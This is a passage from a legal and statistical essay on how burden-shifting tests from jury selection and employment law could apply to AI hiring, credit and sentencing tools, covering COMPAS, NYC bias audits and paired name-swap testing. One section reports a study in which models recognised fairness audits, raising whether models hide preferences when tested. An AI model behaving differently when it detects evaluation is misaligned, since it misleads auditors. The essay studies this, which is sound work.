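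In an invented example, an employer uses a screening tool to choose whom to interview for a group of similar jobs. The tool advances 120 of 600 white applicants (20 per cent) and 48 of 400 Black applicants (12 per cent). The challenger is a rejected Black applicant who wants to contest the decision. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system to make or guide decisions about people. The vendor is the company that built the tool and sold it to the employer.

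At step one, the challenger would point to the gap between the two groups and any other suspicious facts, such as her own close match to the job advertisement. If a judge could infer discrimination from these facts, the employer would have to explain at step two why the tool rejected her. Suppose the employer said she had spent two years out of work. At step three, she would look for white applicants the tool had advanced who had also spent two years out of work. If she found several, and the employer could not point to another difference, the judge could conclude that the two years were not the real reason. The challenger would not need to see the tool's code at any step.

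Much of the test's appeal comes from step two, which requires the side that has the information to explain itself. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviewed court disputes over AI and similar technologies and found that challengers often get stuck before that point. They must justify a request for information about a system, which they cannot do without the information. *Batson* avoids a similar problem by requiring very little from the objector at the start, because the objector has not yet heard the other side's explanation. An applicant who has received only a form email is in the same position.

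In some ways, software should be easier to examine than a prosecutor. Curtis Flowers needed six trials to show a long pattern of strikes, whereas the tool in the example makes a thousand decisions in one round of hiring, presumably by the same method. Someone can also submit the same application to the tool twice, changing only the applicant's name, and nobody can run that experiment on a prosecutor. Judges might also find it less awkward to rule against a tool, because an employer can give a false explanation without lying if it misunderstood the product it bought. But this creates a problem for the analogy, because step three was designed to find out whether a lawyer was sincere, and an employer can be sincere but wrong about its own software.

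### A proposal for risk scores in sentencing

*Beyond Intent* (2021), an unsigned student Note in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out a way to extend the jury cases to algorithms. The Note concerns risk assessment systems, which courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Most of these systems work like automated checklists, adding up a limited number of weighted factors. They exclude race but include proxies, such as a relative's criminal record or the character of the defendant's neighbourhood. A proxy is a neutral-looking feature that carries information about a protected trait.

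An equal protection claim against such a score would normally require proof of discriminatory purpose, a requirement the author thinks does not suit algorithms. The software has no intentions, the sentencing judge did not choose its factors, and the designers of a complex system may be unable to explain how it produced a score.

The proposed effects-plus framework draws on two areas, jury selection and voting, where the U.S. Supreme Court has been more willing to infer purpose from results. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Mexican American defendant challenged a Texas system in which prominent locals known as key men recommended people for jury service. The defendant made out a prima facie case by showing that the system produced too few Hispanic jurors and was open to abuse. In *Rogers v. Lodge* (1982), the Court inferred a discriminatory purpose behind an election system from facts such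 as the absence of any elected Black official and a history of discrimination. The dissenters complained that the majority had not identified whose purpose it was.

Under the proposal, the challenger would first show with statistics that a risk assessment system has a racially disparate effect. She would then show that the outcome the system predicts is susceptible to racial bias. The proposal's main example is arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a system designed to predict arrests will give Black people higher scores even when its predictions are accurate.

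The state would then have to give a neutral reason for using the system. Accuracy might be reason enough if the system predicts the outcome the state cares about. If it predicts a substitute, such as arrest instead of crime, the state would need a reason other than general accuracy, and it would bear the burden of persuasion. If a human judge consulted the score at all, the state could not simply reply that the judge made the final decision. The challenger could offer evidence that the designers meant to discriminate, but would not have to.

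This is a bigger change than the author suggests, because under *Batson* the objector always bears the burden of persuasion. The Court found a discriminatory purpose in both *Snyder* and *Flowers*, and in *Flowers* it did not rely on statistics alone. Yet the author cites *Snyder* for the idea that the usual requirement of intent does not apply to strikes, and treats *Flowers* as a case in which statistics were enough. The proposal is closer to *Castaneda*, which concerned how officials compile a jury pool. The author also has to distinguish *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Court refused to infer from statewide statistics that there was a discriminatory purpose behind one man's death sentence. In a school admissions dispute, the current justices are due to consider what evidence of disparate impact can prove, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored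 By Trump*.

### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

The paper applies its proposal to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, using a well-known challenge to the tool. Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a COMPAS report that gave Loomis high scores, on a scale of one to ten, for three kinds of risk. Corrections officials had warned in the same file that the scores should not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless listed "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" among his reasons for ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

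Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which listed 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

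But a defendant with a correct list of his answers still doesn't know what the software did with them. Cen and colleagues point out that one person's inputs and score cannot show whether the result came from facts about him, from the average for his group, or from a comparison with the wrong population. Loomis could have been compared with the wrong population, because COMPAS used a national sample and nobody had yet completed a study of how well it worked in Wisconsin.

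Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and the argument that followed resembled step two of *Batson*. The state said that using sex made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. The court accepted this reason, adding that a more accurate score served defendants as well as institutions. It did so even though the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought the software counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared men with other men and women with other women. Nobody outside Northpointe could settle the question, so the court had little means of testing whether the software used sex in the way the state described.

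The court added that Loomis had not shown by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that the sentencing judge had relied on sex. It also noted that the judge later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the COMPAS report. Under *Miller-El*, a prosecutor could not improve his reasons afterwards in this way. The cases differ because nobody had accused the Wisconsin judge of hiding a motive. But if decision-makers were held to their first explanation, the court would have had to take the COMPAS scores seriously, because they were among the reasons the judge gave when he ruled out probation.

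Loomis made no equal protection claim, and race came up only in the court's warnings about COMPAS. Justice Bradley cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The court did not decide who was right, but it ordered that future COMPAS reports include a notice to judges that some studies had raised questions about racial disparities in the scores.

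The Harvard author imagines the claim about race that Loomis did not bring. Loomis would first show that the use of COMPAS led to racially unequal sentences, and then that bias in arrest data could distort its predictions of future arrest. Wisconsin would have to defend the factors in the score on some ground other than how well they predict arrests. The author suggests that the state could argue that a person's age or maturity is relevant to whether he will reoffend, and that features of his neighbourhood show what support he has.

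Loomis would have had trouble at both stages. Whether COMPAS treats Black defendants worse depends on the measure of fairness, and the author acknowledges that some measures show no clear racial imbalance. Loomis would also have had to connect the scores to the sentences, even though the judge in his own case had denied that the scores made any difference. If he succeeded, the answers the author would accept from the state are hard to distinguish from the one the author rules out. Age, for example, is relevant because younger people reoffend more often, but the state's evidence for that would probably come from the same arrest records.

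The author concedes that states have easily found race-neutral reasons in jury cases, and that the proposal "may not in practice diminish the government's ability to evade searching review". But the author hopes that challengers would at least reach step two, and that officials who knew they might have to explain a system would want to understand it before using it, and might choose a simpler one. That is plausible for a tool like COMPAS, which relies mainly on standard regression, a long-established way of combining weighted factors. Northpointe's secrecy was the main obstacle to explaining Loomis's score, and a state that had to explain the score would have had good reason to demand disclosure when it bought the tool.

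### Hiring, credit and benefits

The Harvard proposal covers only the government's use of risk scores in criminal cases. The same three steps could apply to other decisions, though different people would have to carry them out. In the table, a dagger (†) marks anything that has no counterpart in a courtroom.

| | Jury selection | Hiring | Credit | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who objects | The opposing lawyer, who sees every strike | A rejected applicant, who may not know that software was involved † | A refused borrower, who does not see other people's applications † | A claimant whose benefits an agency has refused or cut, who does not see other people's files † |
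| Who answers | The lawyer who made the strike | The employer, which may need the vendor to explain the tool † | The lender, which may be using a score from another company † | The agency, which may be using a contractor's system † |
| Who rules | The trial judge, on the spot | A judge or jury, long after the decision | A judge or jury, long after the decision | Often a hearing officer within the agency †, then a judge |
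| What is compared | Struck jurors and similar jurors whom the lawyer kept | Rejected and advanced applicants; the same application with only the name changed † | Refused and approved borrowers; the same application with a signal of race changed † | Claimants with similar needs; the same file with a signal of race changed † |
| What the remedy is | The juror sits or selection starts again; on appeal, a new trial | A fresh decision, a job or money; changes to the tool for all applicants † | A fresh decision or money; changes to the scoring model † | Restored benefits; changes to the system for all claimants † |

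Most of the daggers in the first two rows mark disadvantages for the challenger. A defence lawyer knows how many Black jurors the prosecutor has struck because he was in the room. In the invented example, the employer holds the figures of 120 and 48, and the rejected applicant has no obvious way to learn them. The employer may have no idea why the tool ranked her where it did, whereas a prosecutor can be asked about his own reasons. If the deployer bought its system from a vendor, the company that could explain it may not be a party to the case. Cen and colleagues note that courts give outsiders stronger protection against demands for evidence.

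The entries marked with daggers in the last row could favour the challenger, but they also give deployers and vendors more reason to fight a finding of discrimination. If a judge upholds a *Batson* objection, the ruling directly affects one strike in one trial. A finding that a screening tool discriminated against one applicant would cast doubt on many of its other decisions, including those it made for other employers using the same product.

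### Employment law already has a similar procedure

*Batson* borrowed its three steps from employment law, so a judge hearing a case about a hiring tool would not need to borrow anything from jury selection. Justice Powell, who wrote *Batson*, had written the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) thirteen years earlier. The aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas had discharged Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, who then took part in disruptive and illegal protests against it. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it turned him down because of the protests.

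Powell held that Green could make out a prima facie case by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company met its burden of production by citing the protests. Green was then entitled to show that this reason was a pretext. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested that he look for white workers who had done similar things and whom the company had kept or hired. Lawyers later made the same comparison between jurors.

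The first step is easier here than under *Batson*. The applicant in the invented example could probably satisfy it without knowing the overall figures, by showing that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her while advancing white applicants. She might have trouble proving her qualifications if the tool's purpose is to judge them, but a list of requirements in the job advertisement would help. Courts have also used the procedure in cases about housing, contracts, age and disability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026).

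The latest major ruling on the procedure is *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's juvenile corrections agency. The agency gave a management job she wanted to a lesbian woman, demoted Ames, and gave her old position to a gay man. Lower courts dismissed her claim because she belonged to a majority group and had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual kind of employer that discriminates against the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the law protects individuals, whatever group they belong to, and repeated that the person suing bears the burden of persuasion throughout. A white applicant could therefore challenge a screening tool, including one that an employer had adjusted to advance more Black people, on the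 same terms as a Black applicant.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with the result but criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* procedure. He argued that judges had invented it for trials without juries, with no basis in the text of Title VII. Courts now use it mainly at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case before trial because no important fact is in real dispute. A worker at that stage need only show that a jury has something to decide, and Thomas thought the three steps led judges to demand more. Law professor Sandra Sperino makes a related criticism in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, that courts at step two give considerable weight to an employer's stated reason without requiring full proof of it. For an AI decision, this would mean giving weight to an unchecked account of the software.

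The Supreme Court has so far left the procedure in place, turning down one challenge in January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026) and another in October (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*). Lower courts differ on how much depends on it. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, held in December 2025 that a worker who fails the three steps may still have enough evidence for a trial, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Beyond Burden Shifting* (2026).

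The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the three steps in August 2026 in *Brandon Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*, although two of the three judges on the panel said they would welcome a chance to reconsider the steps. Procter & Gamble had dismissed Holloway, citing breaches of its purchasing rules and his use of a company credit card for about $215 of personal expenses. He believed the company treated colleagues of another race more leniently. He passed step one but lost at step three, because he had gathered no evidence about those colleagues and admitted that his claim rested on how he and other people felt.

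Holloway knew who his colleagues were, but an applicant rejected by a screening tool has usually never met the other applicants. *Batson* is useful here because both sides in a jury case have heard the other jurors' answers, and the prosecutor must explain the strike before he has had much time to invent a better reason. Employers often explain a rejection only after someone complains. A version of *Batson* for hiring tools could require deployers to record a reason for each rejection when it happens, and to keep the applications that would show whether the tool applied that reason to everyone.

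In other respects, *Batson* gives challengers less than employment law does. A defendant normally cannot question the prosecutor under oath or demand the prosecutor's files before the judge rules on a strike. People who sue employers can do both during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The constitutional rule behind *Batson* applies to the government and to parties choosing a jury, but not to a private company deciding whom to hire or lend to. Title VII covers private employers, and it also allows disparate-impact suits, which do not require proof of discriminatory purpose.

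Title VII has a further advantage for anyone challenging software. Under its text, as Thomas pointed out in *Ames*, a worker can win by proving that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if the employer had other motives. At step three of *McDonnell Douglas*, she must prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. A screening tool may combine dozens of features into one score, so an employer can nearly always name one that lowered it. The tool may well have marked the applicant down both for her two years out of work and for something that revealed her race. The employer's reason would then be true but incomplete, and a test only for false reasons could miss the discrimination.

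## How could a rejected applicant show enough to demand an explanation?

Unlike a defence lawyer, who watches every strike, a rejected applicant knows about only one decision, her own. She can't meet even the low standard set in *Johnson v. California* if she has nothing to compare her rejection with. Outcome statistics and paired tests could help her. Outcome statistics compare the share of each group that the tool advances. In a paired test, someone submits the same application twice, changing only a protected trait or a signal of it, such as the applicant's name.

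### Comparing the two groups

In the invented hiring round, the tool advanced 120 of 600 white applicants (20 per cent) and 48 of 400 Black applicants (12 per cent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance 64 Black applicants, 16 more than it did, to reach a ratio of 0.80.

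The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so an employer with few applicants can fall below 0.80 by bad luck. The two-proportion z test deals with this by dividing the gap between the rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces when both groups have the same underlying rate. The tool advanced 168 of the 1,000 applicants overall, or 16.8 per cent, so

z = (0.20 − 0.12) / √[0.168 × 0.832 × (1/600 + 1/400)] ≈ 3.3.

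Statisticians conventionally treat a score above about 2 as hard to explain by chance. If the tool's choices were unrelated to race, Black applicants would fall this far behind less than once in a thousand rounds.

If a smaller employer used the tool with the same selection rates, it might advance 15 of 75 white applicants and 6 of 50 Black applicants. The ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be only about 1.2, and chance alone would leave Black applicants at least this far behind in roughly one hiring round in six. Two more successful Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.80. These 125 applications are weaker evidence against chance than the three strikes in *Johnson*, a pattern that random strikes would produce about once in 56 attempts.

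With so few applicants, the four-fifths rule is close to useless by itself. Even if the tool gave every applicant the same 20 per cent chance, Black applicants' rate would fall below four-fifths of the white rate in about 28 per cent of rounds of this size. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found more generally that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and flags fair practices a substantial fraction of the time. Under the regulation, a ratio below four-fifths may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Judges also discount small samples. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a man who lost his claim that his employer's promotion interviews disadvantaged men, partly because his sample was small.

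At a very large employer, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If a tool advanced 12,000 of 60,000 white applicants and 7,600 of 40,000 Black applicants, the rates would be 20 and 19 per cent. The ratio of 0.95 would pass the four-fifths rule, yet z would be about 3.9. American courts use both measures and disagree on what to do when they conflict. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court refused to require that a statistically significant difference also be large. For step one, it makes sense to look at both figures, because z shows whether the gap is more than chance would likely produce, and the ratio shows whether it is large enough to justify asking for an explanation.

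Neither figure shows why the gap exists. The agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for disparate-impact cases, where purpose is not at issue. In a procedure modelled on *Batson*, a low ratio would be one suspicious circumstance among others, as the number of Black jurors struck is in jury selection. It would be weaker evidence than that number, because jurors who face a strike have already survived dismissals for cause. Job applicants have passed no such filter, and one group may have had more of the required experience. The challenger could reduce this problem by comparing only applicants who met the requirements in the job advertisement. The employer has the applications, so it would be responsible for pointing out any remaining difference in qualifications at step two.

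### Who has the figures?

The employer also has these figures, or could compile them, and a rejected applicant has few other places to find them. American companies with at least 100 employees file an annual report, the EEO-1, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The report counts employees by job category, race and sex, so it leaves out rejected applicants. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing it and similar reports for other kinds of employer.

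The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, are more useful to an applicant because they tell employers to keep records that permit analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. But the guidelines may not last. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines and, in a separate and slower proceeding, the duty to keep the records. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the withdrawal to the White House for review. Title VII itself would not change, and anyone with the figures could still compare selection rates between groups. However, an applicant who eventually obtained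 a court order for those figures might find that the employer had never recorded them.

In New York City, by contrast, Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces it, told a council committee that the law prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it "has been subject to a bias audit within one year". An independent auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each race and sex, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool. In principle, this gives a rejected applicant most of what she needs for Batson's first step.

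Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. No one can say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that regards its tool's output as one factor among several can conclude that it doesn't have to post anything.

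The city has done little to test such conclusions. The state comptroller reviewed its enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials checked 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the right agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

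A published audit could help a rejected applicant get past step one. If the employer's audit showed a low impact ratio for Black candidates, for example, a Black applicant would have a reasonable start on an inference of discrimination. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours, with six people searching, collecting every audit they could find. They gathered 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with such a result can keep using the tool.

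But she might have trouble connecting it to her own rejection. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used tools from the vendor HireVue. An auditor without enough real data may also use test data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

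Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift the results. Take a group with a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and suppose that x people did not state their race. If all x belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

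s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

In the running example, suppose another 100 people had applied without stating their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 48 out of 500, or 9.6 per cent. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 148 out of 500, or 29.6 per cent. The white rate is 20 per cent, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.48 to 1.48. Missing data on this scale could hide a serious disparity or make one appear where none exists. In the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80 on this worst-case assumption. The figure was 28 per cent when the researchers assumed instead that applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix as the others.

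Another drawback is that audits help applicants only against employers that publish them. A court could count a missing audit in the applicant's favour, much as *Johnson* lets a judge count a prosecutor's refusal to explain a strike. That would be hard to justify under Local Law 144, since an employer with no audit may sincerely believe the law does not cover its tool. It would be fairer under a law that required every employer using screening software to keep the figures.

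### Changing only the name

A paired test does not depend on the employer's records. It adapts a method researchers have long used on human recruiters. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes a similar test for software and explains that the method can show causation because it holds every job-relevant attribute fixed and varies only the trait of interest. The tester needs query access (the ability to submit inputs to the tool and see its outputs) but not the code.

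Suppose that a tester submits 1,000 applications to the tool, each of them once under a white-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name, with these invented results:

| | Advanced under the Black-sounding name | Rejected under the Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced under the white-sounding name | 140 | 60 |
| Rejected under the white-sounding name | 30 | 770 |

In 910 pairs the name made no difference. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores those and uses only the 90 pairs in which the decision flipped. If the tool treated the two sets of names alike, flips would be equally likely in either direction, and about 45 would favour each. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

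(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

The corresponding p-value is about 0.002, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in a thousand tests.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. The tool advanced 200 applications under white-sounding names and 170 under Black-sounding names. If these had come from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, z would be only about 1.7, below the usual cut-off, because differences between the applicants might have caused some of the gap. A paired test removes those differences. The method also works with a language model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question, because random flips should go both ways about equally often. One flipped decision on the challenger's own application would prove little, since it could be random, so she would need to submit the application many times under each name.

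This is better evidence for step one than a gap in outcomes, because the employer cannot reply that the white applicants were better qualified. Two copies of one application also provide the exact match that the dissenters in *Miller-El* demanded.

But a name swap tests only the effect of the name. A tool can also pick up race from a proxy, such as a college or a postcode, which stays the same in both copies of the application. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine general-purpose language models on roughly 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job, after software had removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés. The lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model. A name swap would not have detected these disparities, because the models never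 saw a name.

The researchers who produced these figures work for Eightfold, a vendor whose own tool scored best in the comparison, at 0.957. The disparities could also reflect real differences in experience between the groups. And the lowest ratio may compare groups that are irrelevant to a given challenger's claim. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 came from comparing Native American candidates with Asian candidates. Black candidates scored above the median 96 per cent as often as white candidates, so 0.96 is the relevant ratio for a Black applicant who claims that the model favoured white people.

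### What recent paired tests have found

Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026) ran paired tests on five current language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable sign of discrimination. The study used 12 fictional profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medical triage, and gave each profile 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The study made 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

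The researchers had planned 36 comparisons, setting Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and women's names against men's, in every field and format. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two of these would appear significant by chance even if the models were fair, so the researchers applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction. In hiring and lending, Black-sounding names received ratings about 0.05 points higher than white-sounding names on the five-point scale, which only hints at a small advantage.

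The yes-or-no hiring decisions are the closest match to the invented test above. In those decisions, Black-sounding names were at a disadvantage of 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study could reliably have detected a gap of about half a point. If any of these conditions had produced a gap as large as the invented tool's three points across the five models, the researchers would almost certainly have seen it.

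A candidate's position in the list mattered about as much as any demographic signal. When models ranked four candidates, the effect of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that position mattered more. A tester who always put the white-sounding name first could mistake the effect of position for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake in one follow-up. Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, until the researchers noticed that the schedule had assigned those names to weaker applications more often. The gap disappeared when they compared scores for the same applications.

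The models usually recognised a conventional audit. After ranking four copies of one application under names signalling different races, they described the exercise as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time when asked an open question, and every time when that was one of the options. They also always gave all four copies the same rank. This is weak evidence that the models hide their preferences when tested, because they also tied candidates whose applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer to four identical applications. Such a test therefore cannot show how a model would choose between different people.

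To get round this, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed stronger and weaker applications and balanced the names across many sets, so that no single request looked like an audit. When asked an open question, the models then mentioned a fairness test only 2 per cent of the time. When "a test of fairness" was on a list of options, they chose it 70 per cent of the time. But they chose it 74 per cent of the time for sets with no demographic contrast, so the list itself probably prompted the answer.

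The study does not show that any hiring tool on the market is unbiased. It used short fictional profiles and minimal instructions, mostly with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks have found that bias emerges when prompts include realistic details about the employer. Names were the only signal of race, so the results may not hold when the signal is a dialect or a photograph. To test their method, the study's researchers also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The method recovered the larger ones fairly accurately but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. Their follow-up work ruled out a ranking penalty for Black-sounding names as large as the one reported in an earlier study, but only in hiring.

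Other paired tests have found effects, mostly in favour of women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés into a standard Japanese format and had five models score them under matched male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Since *Ames*, a man could use such a result on the same terms as a woman. Vohra and Ravikiran found no comparable effect, but the two studies used different models, languages, résumés and scales, any of which might explain the disagreement.

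Even with the same models and résumés, a test's result can depend on what the models are asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) had older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 assess identical résumés under male and female names. Overall, the models were about 14 per cent more likely to hire the women, but most models offered the women lower pay. A test of hiring decisions alone would have found discrimination against men and missed the pay discrimination against women.

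### Setting the threshold

Vendors could easily get around a rule that let challengers demand an explanation only if a tool failed one prescribed test. A vendor could have the test compare identical applications side by side, as in the transparent version of Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, and get a perfect score. Gerchick and colleagues cite a similar worry that an auditor may choose the data or the version of the model that gives the best-looking ratio. A passing result should therefore not prevent a challenger with other evidence from reaching step two. The employer can offer that result at step three, where a judge can examine how the vendor designed the test.

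Challengers can be selective too. Someone who runs 20 different tests on a fair tool has a good chance of getting at least one result below the 5 per cent threshold, and could show the judge only that one. A sensible rule would require her to disclose every test she ran and, ideally, to write down her method beforehand. There is little reason to be stricter than that, because if a judge wrongly finds for her at step one, the employer only has to explain a fair decision. That may be expensive if it needs the vendor's help, but it is much less serious than losing the case. Wrongly rejecting her evidence, however, ends the challenge before anyone has had to give a reason.

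A statistically significant gap among applicants who met the advertised requirements should therefore be enough, as should a sound paired test. The ordinary showing under *McDonnell Douglas*, which requires no statistics, should also be enough. It matters most for people who apply to small employers, whose figures will rarely reach significance. These applicants could also combine figures from several employers that use the same tool. Eight employers with 75 white and 50 Black applicants each would together have the 600 and 400 of the running example, and the z score would rise from 1.2 for one employer to 3.3 for all eight. The applicants would have to compare the two groups within each employer before combining the results. Otherwise, if Black applicants applied more often to the employers that accept fewest people, the combined figures would show a racial gap even if every employer advanced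 both groups at the same rate.

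## What would count as a neutral reason from an AI system?

Once the challenger has raised an inference of discrimination, someone has to give a reason for rejecting her. A prosecutor can explain his own strike, but the hiring manager in the running example only received a list of 168 names from the tool. The vendor may not be able to explain the list either. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that even the experts who built a system may not know how it will behave on new data.

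An employer asked why its AI system rejected an applicant can truthfully reply that her score was too low. That would probably pass under *Purkett*, since low scores are not peculiar to any race, but it only restates the rejection. The manager could instead read her application for the first time and find something wrong with it, but she was rejected because of her score, before the manager had read the application.

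American credit law has a sensible rule for lenders that use scoring software first and human judgement afterwards. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires these lenders to take their reasons for a denial from the stage that the applicant failed. If hiring worked the same way, an employer whose tool had screened someone out would have to explain what the tool did. The credit rule has much the same purpose as Justice Souter's in *Miller-El*, which stops a prosecutor from replacing his original reason with a better one.

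### Four explanations of one rejection

Suppose that the tool is a simple scorecard. It awards points for four things and advances anyone with at least 68. The challenger scored 60. (All these figures are invented, and real tools usually combine many more features in less tidy ways.)

| | Her points | Average for applicants who barely passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to required skills | 30 | 26 | 21 |
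| Years of experience | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| Unbroken employment | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| College attended | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 69 | 55 |

Lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of employment". The software compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and lists the factors where she fell furthest short. The CFPB commentary lets lenders use either of the averages in the table. Compared with people who barely passed, the challenger fell short on experience (by 6 points), unbroken employment (5) and college (2). Compared with all applicants, she fell short on unbroken employment (4) and college (1), and experience drops off the list because she was slightly above average. The main reason she is given therefore depends on which average the lender uses, and she is unlikely to be told which one it was.

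Reason codes also leave out how a factor counted against someone. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An employer with the same freedom could write "employment history", which might refer to a two-year break, frequent changes of job or the wrong former employers. The challenger needs to know which it was before she can look for white applicants with the same problem.

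Feature attributions put a number on each feature's contribution, even in models that have no table of points. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. The software starts from a reference applicant and replaces that person's features with the challenger's, one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. It does this, in principle, for every possible order of features. The attribution for feature i is

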